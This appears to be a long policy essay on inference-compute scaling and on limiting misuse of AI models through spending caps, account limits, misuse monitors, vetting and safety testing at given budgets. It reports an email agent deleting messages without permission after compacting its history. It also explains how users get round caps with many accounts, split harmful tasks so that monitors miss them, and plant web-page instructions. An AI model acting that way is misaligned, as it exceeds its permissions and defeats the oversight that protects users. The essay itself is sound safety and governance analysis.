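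Research judgement was a harder limit to overcome in mid-2026. Brown wrote a doctoral thesis on poker-playing programs and uses poker to test new models. The models made his algorithms about a thousand times faster, which shocked him. He then asked for a new algorithm better than anything published, and they couldn't produce one even with a lot of time. Mythos Preview similarly found nothing new on AES until a researcher pushed it to keep looking.

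Neither example involves the latest models, and Brown acknowledged that a better scaffold might have helped. He also said that research judgement improved with each release and might soon become good enough to be useful, as coding and mathematics already had. If so, training will have removed a limit that more spending on inference could not. Developers would then have to remeasure how much each new model gains from a larger budget.

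### Tasks that gain nothing or get worse

Questions of fact are the clearest case where more reasoning doesn't help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models answering from memory. Longer reasoning did not consistently make them more accurate or reduce the number of invented facts. Some models made up fewer facts, but only because they declined to answer more often. Others settled on a wrong answer early and then invented details to support it. According to the paper, reasoning cannot add information a model doesn't already have.

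Users can easily get around this limit by letting the model search the web. Looking up Lincoln's birthday that way costs a few cents. The limit matters more when the information isn't public, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run, because neither one large query nor a thousand small ones can provide it.

More reasoning can also make results worse. *CaveBench* (2026) asked two models 200 questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. Raising the reasoning effort improved the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74% but lowered a Gemini model's score from 15.5% to 8%. The effect also varied by task. Sol went from four right answers out of ten to all ten on one kind of pendulum, but from seven to five on a problem about stress in transparent materials. *CaveBench* suggests that with longer reasoning, a model attends to more details in an image but does not necessarily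 interpret them correctly. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also found that more reasoning did not always raise the success rate of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on agent tasks.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison, covering eight models on four benchmarks. At higher effort, models usually solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at its "high" setting and 73 at the next one up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before.

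This doesn't show that extra effort caused the failures. A model that tries a task once at each setting, with a 50% chance of success at both, will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at another set of 113 software tasks, with four attempts at each setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Most models still lost some tasks, but this could also be luck, since a task with a 25% chance of success per attempt would count as lost about 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues say the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance.

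A performance curve can exaggerate the value of spending if part of the money goes into finding an existing answer, which won't be there when the problem is new. On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the software projects still contained the official fix in their history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at its highest tested setting, and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59% at both settings. There were only 44 tasks, though, and some other models still improved with more effort, including Kimi K3, which rose from 55% to 70%.

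A user with a larger budget can still choose a cheaper effort setting. With a reliable verifier, the user can start at the lowest setting and move to the highest only after a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the command-line tasks, this raised the success rate from 83% to 89% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest setting.

Low effort is sometimes far too little, though. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna made four low-effort attempts at each of the 113 software tasks and solved only five of the tasks. When it made one low-effort attempt and followed each failure with an attempt at a much higher setting, it solved 57% at an average cost of 31 cents per task. The gain came from working longer within an attempt, and a few more short attempts did not produce the same gain. Even so, a $1 cap would have allowed the typical successful run.

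### Doing more work or trying harder

Spending on AI models has also risen because people give them larger jobs. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates this increase from spending more on the same job. He suggests comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same work.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $5 and a ten-hour task for $50. The longer task costs the model ten times as much because it contains more work, but the model's cost is still 5% of the person's. If the ten-hour task cost the model $500 instead, its cost per hour of human work would be ten times what it was on the one-hour task.

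Greenblatt expects models to start out in the cheap, proportional range and then reach a length of task at which costs rise much faster. He gives the example of a field where answers are easy to check, and where a model needs eight times as much computation to double the length of task it can complete. If that began at ten hours in the example above, the costs would be:

| Length of task | Cost of a person | Cost of the model |
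|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $400 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $25,600 |

More spending still helps here, but once tasks run past 40 hours, hiring a person soon makes more sense. A better model can extend the range of tasks that are cheap, so that an 80-hour task costs perhaps $400. That is far less than before, though still more than a ten-hour task costs.

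Greenblatt's figures are illustrations, not measurements. Ord replied that in real data, task length appeared to grow more than proportionally with computation at low spending, and for some models as roughly the fifth power. Greenblatt answered, and Ord accepted, that those curves came from cutting long runs off early, so they probably understate what a model could do if it worked to a low budget from the start.

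Users can often get around a per-query cap on a larger job by completing parts of it in separate queries and saving the results, as with the files of a software project. Extra effort on one hard step is more difficult to divide between queries.

### Time as a limit

Some of the largest budgets would take too long to spend. Brown noted in his Stanford slides that each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the one before, so waiting time eventually becomes a bottleneck. Parallel methods are faster but use computation less efficiently.

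The speed at which a model writes limits how much money a single chain of reasoning can use in a day. If Anthropic's Fable 5.2 wrote 65 tokens a second, the speed that Tirmazi and colleagues give for its predecessor, it would produce 5.6 million tokens a day, which would cost about $225 at $40 per million. Spending $100,000 on the output of one such chain would take well over a year. The attack on HAWK cost that much in 60 hours only because several agents worked on it at once.

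Adding agents shortens only the part of the work that they can share. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among n agents, a job that would take one agent T hours takes:

time = T × (s + (1 − s) / n)

A 1,000-hour job that is 10% serial takes 109 hours with 100 agents and just over 100 hours with a million, because the serial part takes 100 hours no matter how much is spent on agents. Brown told the No Priors podcast that this kind of limit was his main reason for doubting that AI models could make themselves vastly more intelligent overnight. The models' best results depend on long runs, so each round of improvement would take time.

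Deadlines can make extra reasoning useless or harmful. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested three models on parts of League of Legends, a video game that doesn't pause while a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low and medium effort, but only six at high effort. None of the models completed more tasks when it reasoned more. The test did not isolate the effect of delay, so slow responses may not fully explain the results.

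Even without a deadline, waiting can cost more than the computation. Sun and colleagues valued a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At its highest tested setting, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $1.24 per SWE-Bench Pro task, but about six minutes of waiting raised the full cost to $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. Someone who can leave agents running for a week loses almost nothing from the delay, so time limits a patient attacker much less than one who must act before a target notices or repairs a weakness.

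## Does it help to limit the user, or everyone, instead of the query?

A user who can wait weeks for a result needs only enough money, so a provider that wants to contain such a user has to limit total spending. A per-query cap doesn't do this alone. Let c be the cap, q the number of queries an account can send in a day, a the number of accounts the user controls and d the number of days. Then:

total spending ≤ c × q × a × d

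With a cap of $1 per query, ten accounts that each send 1,000 queries a day can use up to $300,000 of inference in 30 days, three times the cost of finding the attack on HAWK. Each account would send one query every 86 seconds, which a scaffold can easily do.

The per-query cap limits the total only if something also limits the other three factors. If a user can always open another account, the total has no upper limit, however small the cap. Halving the cap does little against someone who can send twice as many queries, although chaining more queries adds overhead.

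### Limits on an account's total use

A cumulative limit bounds an account's spending directly. If each account can spend at most M dollars a month, then over m months:

total spending ≤ M × a × m

This bound no longer depends on the per-query cap or the number of queries. With a limit of $1,000 a month per account, the ten accounts in the example could spend $10,000 in a month instead of $300,000, whether on 10,000 one-dollar queries or on ten $1,000 queries.

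A limit on the number of requests is much weaker. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the controls that four large providers offered in May 2026. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest 4,000. Fifty a minute is 72,000 a day, so with a $1 cap per query, the request limit alone would allow up to $72,000 of spending a day. Anthropic's monthly spending limits would stop the account long before that.

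Existing limits depend mostly on how much a customer has paid, which is weak evidence of what the customer intends. OpenAI's five paid tiers require total payments of $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. A customer who has paid fairly little can therefore qualify for a large monthly allowance.

A monthly limit also doesn't cap total spending over time. An account limited to $1,000 a month can spend $60,000 in five years, and as prices fall, each month's allowance buys more than the last. A lifetime limit would cap the total, but it would also cut off every long-standing customer.

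A cumulative limit mostly burdens heavy users. A thousand coding agents, which together cost $705 an hour as calculated earlier, would use up a $1,000 limit in 85 minutes. The attack on HAWK was legitimate research, and a limit low enough to stop a criminal from doing that work would have stopped the researchers too.

When a company builds a product on a model, thousands of its customers may share one account with the provider. The provider can limit the company's total usage, but only the company can tell its customers apart. The company would therefore have to set a limit for each customer, as OpenAI already advises.

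A provider could instead limit what all its users spend together. Opening more accounts wouldn't get around this limit, but it would have to be very low to matter. Suppose a million customers each spend $100 a month. The $300,000 project is 0.3% of their combined $100 million monthly spending, so a limit low enough to block it would also block almost all ordinary use. A shared limit makes more sense for a narrow service with few customers, such as a specialist biology model offered separately.

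### What another account costs

Cumulative limits depend on how hard it is for one person to get more accounts. Let S be the amount of use someone wants to buy, L the most that one account can spend during the project, and f the cost of obtaining each account, including whatever it takes to pass the provider's checks. The person needs S / L accounts and pays:

total cost = S × (1 + f / L)

For $100,000 of use, with two invented values for the cost of an account:

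| Limit per account | Accounts needed | Total cost if each account costs $1 | Total cost if each account costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | $100,010 | $110,000 |
| $1,000 | 100 | $100,100 | $200,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $101,000 | $1.1 million |

Lowering the limit from $10,000 to $100 adds less than 1% to the project's cost when accounts are cheap, but multiplies it by ten when they are expensive. A low limit and a strict identity check therefore work much better together than separately.

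Identity checks burden everyone who has to pass them, including people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Current checks are fairly light. All four providers in Ansari's survey can trace requests to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full customer checks that financial regulation requires. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances.

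The best public evidence on how well account limits hold comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so these accounts had also evaded its regional restrictions.

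That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If each had cost five cents, about the price of the short reasoning question in the first section, the average account would have spent about $33. Many of the accounts could have stayed below even a $100 limit.

One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. With 20,000 accounts, a limit of $5 a month each would still allow $100,000 of use a month, enough to cover the cost of the HAWK attack. A limit that low would also make the accounts useless to most paying customers.

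A would-be attacker may not be able to do the same. The companies were well funded, and the large network also carried requests from unrelated customers. It is also easier to spread the collection of millions of separate answers across accounts than to spread one long project, whose results must be combined. But the figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected and chose to report. Other developers had similar trouble. Just Security, a law and national security publication, reported that three leading US developers disclosed large-scale copying that February. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

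Anthropic eventually identified the campaigns, and it detected the largest while it was still under way. Individual prompts could look ordinary, and the pattern became clear only when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Account limits alone did not prevent the copying, but comparing accounts helped expose it.

### Higher limits for vetted users

A provider can reduce the burden on heavy users by setting a low limit for new accounts and a higher one for customers it has vetted. A hospital laboratory or a security company could then run large jobs that an anonymous customer could not. Some services already restrict their most capable models. Ansari reports that Google's cloud platform requires customers to accept additional terms for certain Anthropic models, and keeps their prompts and the models' responses for 60 days.

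Vetting needs staff who can judge whether a project is genuine, and an appeal process for people they wrongly refuse. It also favours applicants from established institutions, because an independent researcher may have an equally good reason to use the model but find it harder to prove.

The provider also has to protect the higher tier more carefully. If new accounts are limited to $100 and vetted ones to $100,000, a single fraudulent or stolen vetted account can spend as much as a thousand new ones. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the groups for which a provider might want to make exceptions.

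### Reviewing a user's queries together

Spending limits restrict harmless and harmful work alike. A provider can be more selective by reviewing what people use the model for, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that users can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. To catch this, the provider has to review a user's queries together, which it can do only if it knows which queries come from the same user.

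Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well automated monitors do this within a single conversation. They built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tried 17 monitor configurations. In 582 of the transcripts, a user had divided a harmful task into parts, and another 583 were harmless counterparts. On these two sets, monitors that judged the agent's actions had a 95% chance of giving a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

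The monitors were much worse at detecting when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first warning came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harmful goal, typically a span of ten messages. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when the task was split into parts. A late warning can still lead to a ban, but it can't get stolen data back. An early warning interrupts work before the agent has done anything harmful.

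False alarms are also a problem because misuse is rare. The study let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If a provider with a million users, ten of them dangerous, accepted the same rate, it could flag 100,000 innocent people to find at most ten dangerous ones. At a rate of 0.1%, it would still flag about 1,000 innocent people. The test was also easier than a provider's task because all the evidence was in one transcript, while in practice it may be spread over several conversations or accounts.

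### How many chances does the provider get?

A monitor doesn't have to be very reliable if a dangerous project takes many queries. AI safety researchers made this argument in 2024 about biological weapons. They assumed that a small group without top experts would need a model's help with many different problems, which would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. The provider would have to notice only one of those queries to ban the user and call the police.

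The formula for parallel sampling applies again, but repetition now helps the provider. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful query has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100. The proposal also called for identity checks to keep banned users from returning, and for human experts to examine the most suspicious queries.

A per-query cap could strengthen this safeguard by making users send more queries. A $100,000 project needs at least 1,000 queries under a $100 cap and 100,000 under a $1 cap. If the monitor catches 0.1% of harmful queries, 1,000 queries give a 63% chance of detection, and 100,000 make it almost certain. But a smaller query gives the monitor less evidence. If it caught only 0.001% of the smaller queries, the chance of detection across all 100,000 would still be 63%. Lowering the cap helps only if the number of queries rises faster than the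 chance of catching each one falls.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor's chance of catching one query doesn't depend on whether it missed others. But a monitor that fails to recognise one part of a project as harmful may miss similar parts for the same reason. Suppose it catches every harmful query from one user in 20 and none from the other 19. It still catches 5% of harmful queries on average, but it will never catch more than 5% of the users, however many queries they send.

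Even a 99.4% chance of detection may not be enough if many people try. With 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one escapes detection is about 70%. The 2024 proposal therefore included tightening the safeguards or closing the service if several serious investigations were open at once.

Since then, models have become able to work as agents for days on one instruction, so a project that once took 100 exchanges might take five. If the provider reviewed only the user's requests, and still caught 5% of harmful ones, its chance of detecting the project would fall from 99.4% to 23%. It can recover much of that loss by reviewing the agent's individual steps. GPT-6 Astra averaged 108 steps on each physics research task, which would give a monitor about as many chances as the original argument assumed.

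The provider also has less time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the Zero Energy network in 15.4 hours, so a human review the next day could come too late. Automated monitors would have to pause the agent while people investigated. Cheaper models also give reviewers more work, because people use them more. If reviewers examine 0.1% of queries, a million queries a day produce 1,000 cases, and a billion produce a million.

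The argument still works best for projects that need sustained help. It is weaker if one answer provides most of what an attacker needs, or if many small crimes each need only a few queries. For ordinary cybercrime, a provider might accept missing some cases and aim to limit total damage. That would be a poor approach to biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### A tight cap may weaken a safeguard

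Models also use reasoning to decide whether to refuse a request, so a cap can reduce the computation available for safety. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, using two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They tried to make the models break clear rules, for example by planting false instructions in a web page. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of successful attacks usually fell, often almost to zero.

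The results were mixed for realistic misuse requests. Some requests fall in a grey area, such as those for general information about an illegal act, and human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Attackers could find wordings that were not clearly forbidden, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop them. In a few settings, a little more reasoning at first made attacks more successful. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

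*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open-weight models, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning made the models easier to attack.

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested a dollar cap. A cap would probably have to be very low to interfere with safety reasoning. At Fable 5.2's output price, a cent pays for only 250 tokens, which lets the model reason only briefly about a difficult request. A provider could avoid the problem by not counting safety reasoning toward the user's budget, or by using a separate monitor that the cap doesn't affect.

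### Counting use across providers

A user who reaches one provider's limit can continue with another. If five providers each allow $1,000 a month, one person can spend $5,000 a month and use files to move the work between models. Holding that person to $1,000 in total would require someone to add up their spending at all five.

Much of the technology for this already exists. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce restrictions. Ansari rates 15 as deployable now, two as near-term, two as needing more research and one as speculative. "Deployable" means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology, usually for billing or security, so the rating does not establish that the mechanism would work as regulation.

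Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. The adversary could be the developer of the model, the company that runs it, a user, or someone who retrains it, and each could have low, medium or high resources. Against users, Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate when resources are low, six when they are medium and three when they are high. The ratings for the four mechanisms most relevant to a cumulative limit are:

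| Mechanism | User with low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each query | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Controlling who gets access | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Rate limits and quotas | Adequate | Partial | Partial |

Providers can accurately count any user's tokens, but a well-resourced user can hide their identity. The copying campaigns fit this assessment, but the ratings are one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked only seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed on five, and nobody independently checked the ratings against adversaries.

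All of these mechanisms also depend on the company that runs the model. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs its own models, because the state can ignore or falsify any count.

A national regulator could require companies that do cooperate to count tokens and identify customers, and could then combine their records. It would have no authority over foreign providers that don't sell in the country. Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's and Google's offer models from several developers, so they could add up a customer's use across those models, but not what the customer buys elsewhere. Under an international agreement, countries could also share records of where providers process requests, which no single regulator can see in full.

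Ansari compares this with the rules against money laundering, under which banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and regulators adjust the thresholds over time. These rules show that companies can check customers on a very large scale. They also show how much cooperation a shared count would need, since they took about 30 years to develop and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions.

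In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suggests a simpler rule under which cloud companies would report unusually large amounts of inference computation to regulators, unless the customer had permission or was already trusted. The threshold would be somewhere above the amount of computation used to train the model.

That threshold would be far too high to catch any of the projects discussed so far. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, by the usual approximation. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which Caputo gives as typical of leading models at the time, inference would match training only after about 45 trillion tokens. Even at $1 per million tokens, that would cost $45 million, or 450 times as much as the HAWK attack. Caputo recognises that the rule might fail if dangerous work doesn't need an extraordinary amount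 of computation. A much lower threshold would catch more projects, but also many more ordinary customers.

A shared count would also reduce privacy. A record of tokens and dollars reveals fairly little, but a regulator who wants to know what a large project is for has to examine its content. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and says it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow enough of it. Providers currently limit how long they keep such records. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. These rules protect confidential work but also limit how much of a long project a reviewer can see.

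### Models that no provider can meter

None of these limits applies to an open-weight model on the user's own computers. No provider can count the tokens or suspend the user's account, and the user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Ansari concludes that the remaining option is to govern the hardware. For example, a cloud company can identify a customer who rents its chips, but not someone who already owns enough of them.

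Limits on commercial models therefore matter only for work that open-weight models cannot do at a price the attacker can afford. At the prices given earlier, DeepSeek V4-Pro could use 50 times as many tokens as Anthropic's Opus and still cost less. If the extra tokens let it do the same job, limits on commercial models would not stop the attacker. On harder tasks, it might fail at any budget the attacker could afford, in which case those limits would still matter.

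Copying can narrow the gap between the two kinds of model. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that their abilities will spread further if a company publishes the weights. A provider can quickly close a fraudulent account or lower its limits, but it cannot withdraw a published model or control what people spend on running it.

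## At what budget should a model be tested, and how long does a dollar figure stay valid?

A developer can justify a spending limit only by testing what the model does at that level of spending. If users can combine queries or open extra accounts, the test also has to cover what they could spend in total. In February 2026, a Google release set off a dispute about who should have run such tests, and on which product.

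### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use far more inference compute before they answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described it as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, the company's leading model at the time. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro solved 31.1%, while a preview of Deep Think solved 45.1% at 100 times the cost, according to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*.

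Google released an upgraded Deep Think on 12 February, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. It solved 84.6% of the puzzles but came without a safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thought it "nuts" to skip the report after such a jump in ability. He also worried that companies have an incentive to publish nothing, because outsiders scrutinize the results of those that do publish.

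The critics had a precedent in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a separate card that Google had published for an earlier version in August 2025. Google said that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests and would soon share them.

Brown, who works for Google's competitor OpenAI, thought the critics should instead have faulted earlier safety reports for not measuring what released models could do with more money. Deep Think looked like a scaffold around a model that was already public, and anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for the inference could get as much or more from released models. Brown argued that if developers had always reported what a model could do with, say, $1,000 and a really good scaffold, Deep Think would have changed little, except by giving casual users a good scaffold.

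Mowshowitz accepted about half of this. He thought that if outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one before releasing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic should do the same with their models. If Google's scaffold was better than anything outsiders had, the scaffold needed its own tests. He also thought Brown's exception for casual users was a big one, because much of the difficulty of spending $1,000 well is working out how, and a product that has already solved that problem gives a malicious user something new.

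Brown's premise then turned out to be wrong. The upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released, so outsiders could not have rebuilt it. Mowshowitz reports that 3.1 Pro without Deep Think solved 77.1% of the puzzles at 96 cents each. The new model therefore accounts for 46 points of the 53.5-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, and the extra inference accounts for the other 7.5.

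More spending on the old model would hardly have closed that gap. In the earlier comparison, spending 100 times as much raised the score by 14 points, or 7 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed nearly four million times its normal spending to reach 77.1%. This estimate rests on only two measurements, and someone might have built a better scaffold than Google's. But there is no sign on this benchmark that an outsider could have matched the new Deep Think by spending more on the old model.

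Brown's principle still holds despite the mistake. Once Google had released 3.1 Pro, anyone could build a scaffold around it, so a report that covered only the model's ordinary use would have missed what people could do with a scaffold.

### What Google tested

The results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published the same month, address part of the criticism. Google DeepMind ran the full set of tests in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and ran most of them in Deep Think mode. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. The model did not reach any critical level, but it passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

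The cybersecurity entry bears most directly on inference spending. Google DeepMind found that, after adjusting for cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even at "high levels of inference", Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability. Brown had asked for this kind of comparison, and on hacking it supports Brown's conclusion that Deep Think added little danger, but not the reason Brown gave.

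However, the card gives no budget in tokens or dollars. "High levels of inference" could mean $50 a task or $50,000. The same problem affects the other results. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. The average was still below the alert threshold, but a reader can't tell whether spending ten times as much would have raised it above the threshold. Mowshowitz thought this brief summary was much better than nothing, but unacceptable for a model that might be the best available.

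Google DeepMind includes a "safety buffer" by setting each alert threshold low enough that, if a model stays below it, models developed before the next round of tests should not reach the critical level. The card describes this buffer as an allowance for new models, but the buffer also has to cover users who spend more than the testers did. Suppose the alert threshold on some test is 40%, the critical level is 60%, and a model scores 35% with $100 per task. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 7 points, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a user spending $10,000 per task would score 49%, still below the critical level, but one spending $10 million would score 70%.

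The last figure, Brown's example of what a state could spend on one task, is over 100,000 times the usual test budget of under $100. Brown said the gap exists partly because developers wrote most of their frameworks around 2023, before extra inference helped much. That can't be the whole explanation for Google. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company issued its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, when reasoning models were common.

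### Projecting from small budgets to large ones

Testing a model at a state's budget would be too expensive. At $10 million per attempt, ten attempts at each of ten tasks would cost $1 billion. Testers can instead measure success at several small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts with $10 and 25% with $100. At least three curves fit those results exactly. The first is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which adds 15 points for every tenfold increase. The second uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 to 9 at $10 and 1 to 3 at $100, so they triple with each tenfold increase:

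odds(b) = (1/3) × 3^log₁₀(b / 100)

In the third, the model has already reached a plateau at $100.

| Budget per attempt | Straight line | Odds triple | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (measured) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $100 (measured) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| $10 million | 100% | 99% | 25% |

The straight line can't continue past $10 million, because it would exceed 100%. The odds curve stays below 100%, but the two measurements give no reason to prefer it to a plateau.

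The measurements are also noisy, and projecting from them magnifies the noise. If the 10% and the 25% each come from 100 separate attempts, the straight line's figure of 55% at $10,000 has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, even if the line is the right shape. Those 200 attempts would cost up to $11,000. Running four times as many would halve the margin and cost up to $44,000. Running 100 attempts at the full $10,000 would give a margin of about 10 points with no assumption about shape, but would cost up to $1 million.

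Testers can't rule out the plateau by running more cheap attempts. They have to spend more per attempt, which they can do in steps. Fifty attempts at $1,000 each would cost $50,000 and would usually distinguish 25% from 50%, but not 40% from 50%. If the projection holds at $1,000, testers have more reason to trust it at $10,000, but still little reason to trust it at $10 million.

Predicting success at larger budgets is harder for a single very dangerous task, because the model may never succeed at the small ones. Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%, and they don't show how the rate changes with spending. Testers can instead count partial progress, as AISI can with its 32-step network attack, or use a series of easier tasks. Either approach can fail if one step is much harder than the rest. A model that completes 20 of 32 steps for $100 may finish the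 attack for $200, or it may stay at step 20 at any budget.

Flaws in the scaffold also distort projections. If a simple scaffold causes an early plateau, as it may have done in AISI's June study, the projection will wrongly extend that plateau to every larger budget.

### Why a month of work may need a month of testing

Brown warns that testers may have to run a model for a month to learn what it does after a month. This is a problem of time more than money. At the speed and price used earlier for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, one unbroken chain of reasoning produces about $225 of output a day, or $6,750 in 30 days. A developer can easily afford that, but buying more computers doesn't shorten the month, because each step depends on the one before.

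Running many short attempts in parallel only shows how a model behaves on the first day of a project. Testers could examine the later stages immediately by starting the model partway through. Researchers have done this on a small scale by interrupting agents and handing the work over through a summary. But a model that starts from a prepared record hasn't accumulated four weeks of its own mistakes, abandoned plans and partly retained instructions.

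That history can matter a great deal for safety. The email agent that Wang and colleagues tested began deleting messages without permission only after it had compacted its history, so testers who stopped before the first compaction would have reported that it always obeyed.

Testing for rare behaviour costs even more. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of month-long runs, testers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $6,750 each, those runs would cost about $2 million. They can be done in parallel, so the test still takes a month, but that is a long time to delay a release when a rival may release something better in the meantime.

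A developer could avoid the delay by limiting how long each run may last and raising the limit as the tests progress. Customers might at first get runs of up to a week, and later runs of up to a month. But the limit would have the same weakness as a spending cap, because a user could save the work after a week and start a new run.

### Choosing a budget from the attacker's side

Brown proposed replacing single scores with performance curves and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic high-spending use. Few benchmarks report costs, but Brown named ARC-AGI as an exception. Its organisers reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a task on the original puzzles and 77% at 96 cents a task on the harder set.

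AISI already publishes performance curves. A developer could also use AISI's threshold for a plateau to decide when to stop raising the budget, although testers following that rule on the hacking exercises would not have stopped even at 50 million tokens.

A curve still doesn't show which point on it matters. *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, a post by Cerruti on the blog of the AI platform Hugging Face, proposed choosing the budget by asking who might attack and what they would gain. Besides paying for longer reasoning, Cerruti's attackers write many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more money into whatever seems to be working. Spending a lot makes sense for them if success is valuable enough.

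Suppose success is worth $1 million to a criminal, and one long attempt is the best way to use the money. On the example's odds curve, raising the budget from $10,000 to $100,000 lifts the chance of success from 75% to 90%. Those 15 points are worth $150,000 and cost $90,000, so the criminal gains by spending more. Raising the budget again, to $1 million, would cost another $900,000 and add about 6 points, worth $64,000. The criminal would therefore stop near $100,000, a thousand times the usual test budget. If success were worth only $10,000, the best budget would be around $1,000.

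This gives developers a reason to pick one budget over another, and it suggests a higher budget for bank fraud than for petty theft. It doesn't help much with a state or a terrorist group whose aim has no market price. For them, the limit is how much money they have and how long they can wait.

Cerruti also proposed labeling every safety claim with the conditions under which it holds. For example, a developer might report that a model stayed below the threshold for cyberattacks in 100 attempts at up to $1,000 each, with a named scaffold and the model's safeguards switched off. Google's cybersecurity entry would be far more useful with such a label. Readers could also tell from the label when the claim had expired, for example because someone had published a better scaffold.

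### Legal thresholds based on training

Some regulators face the same difficulty because they decide which models to oversee by how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Ord explains that a threshold lets regulators oversee the few models that might be dangerous and leave the great majority alone.

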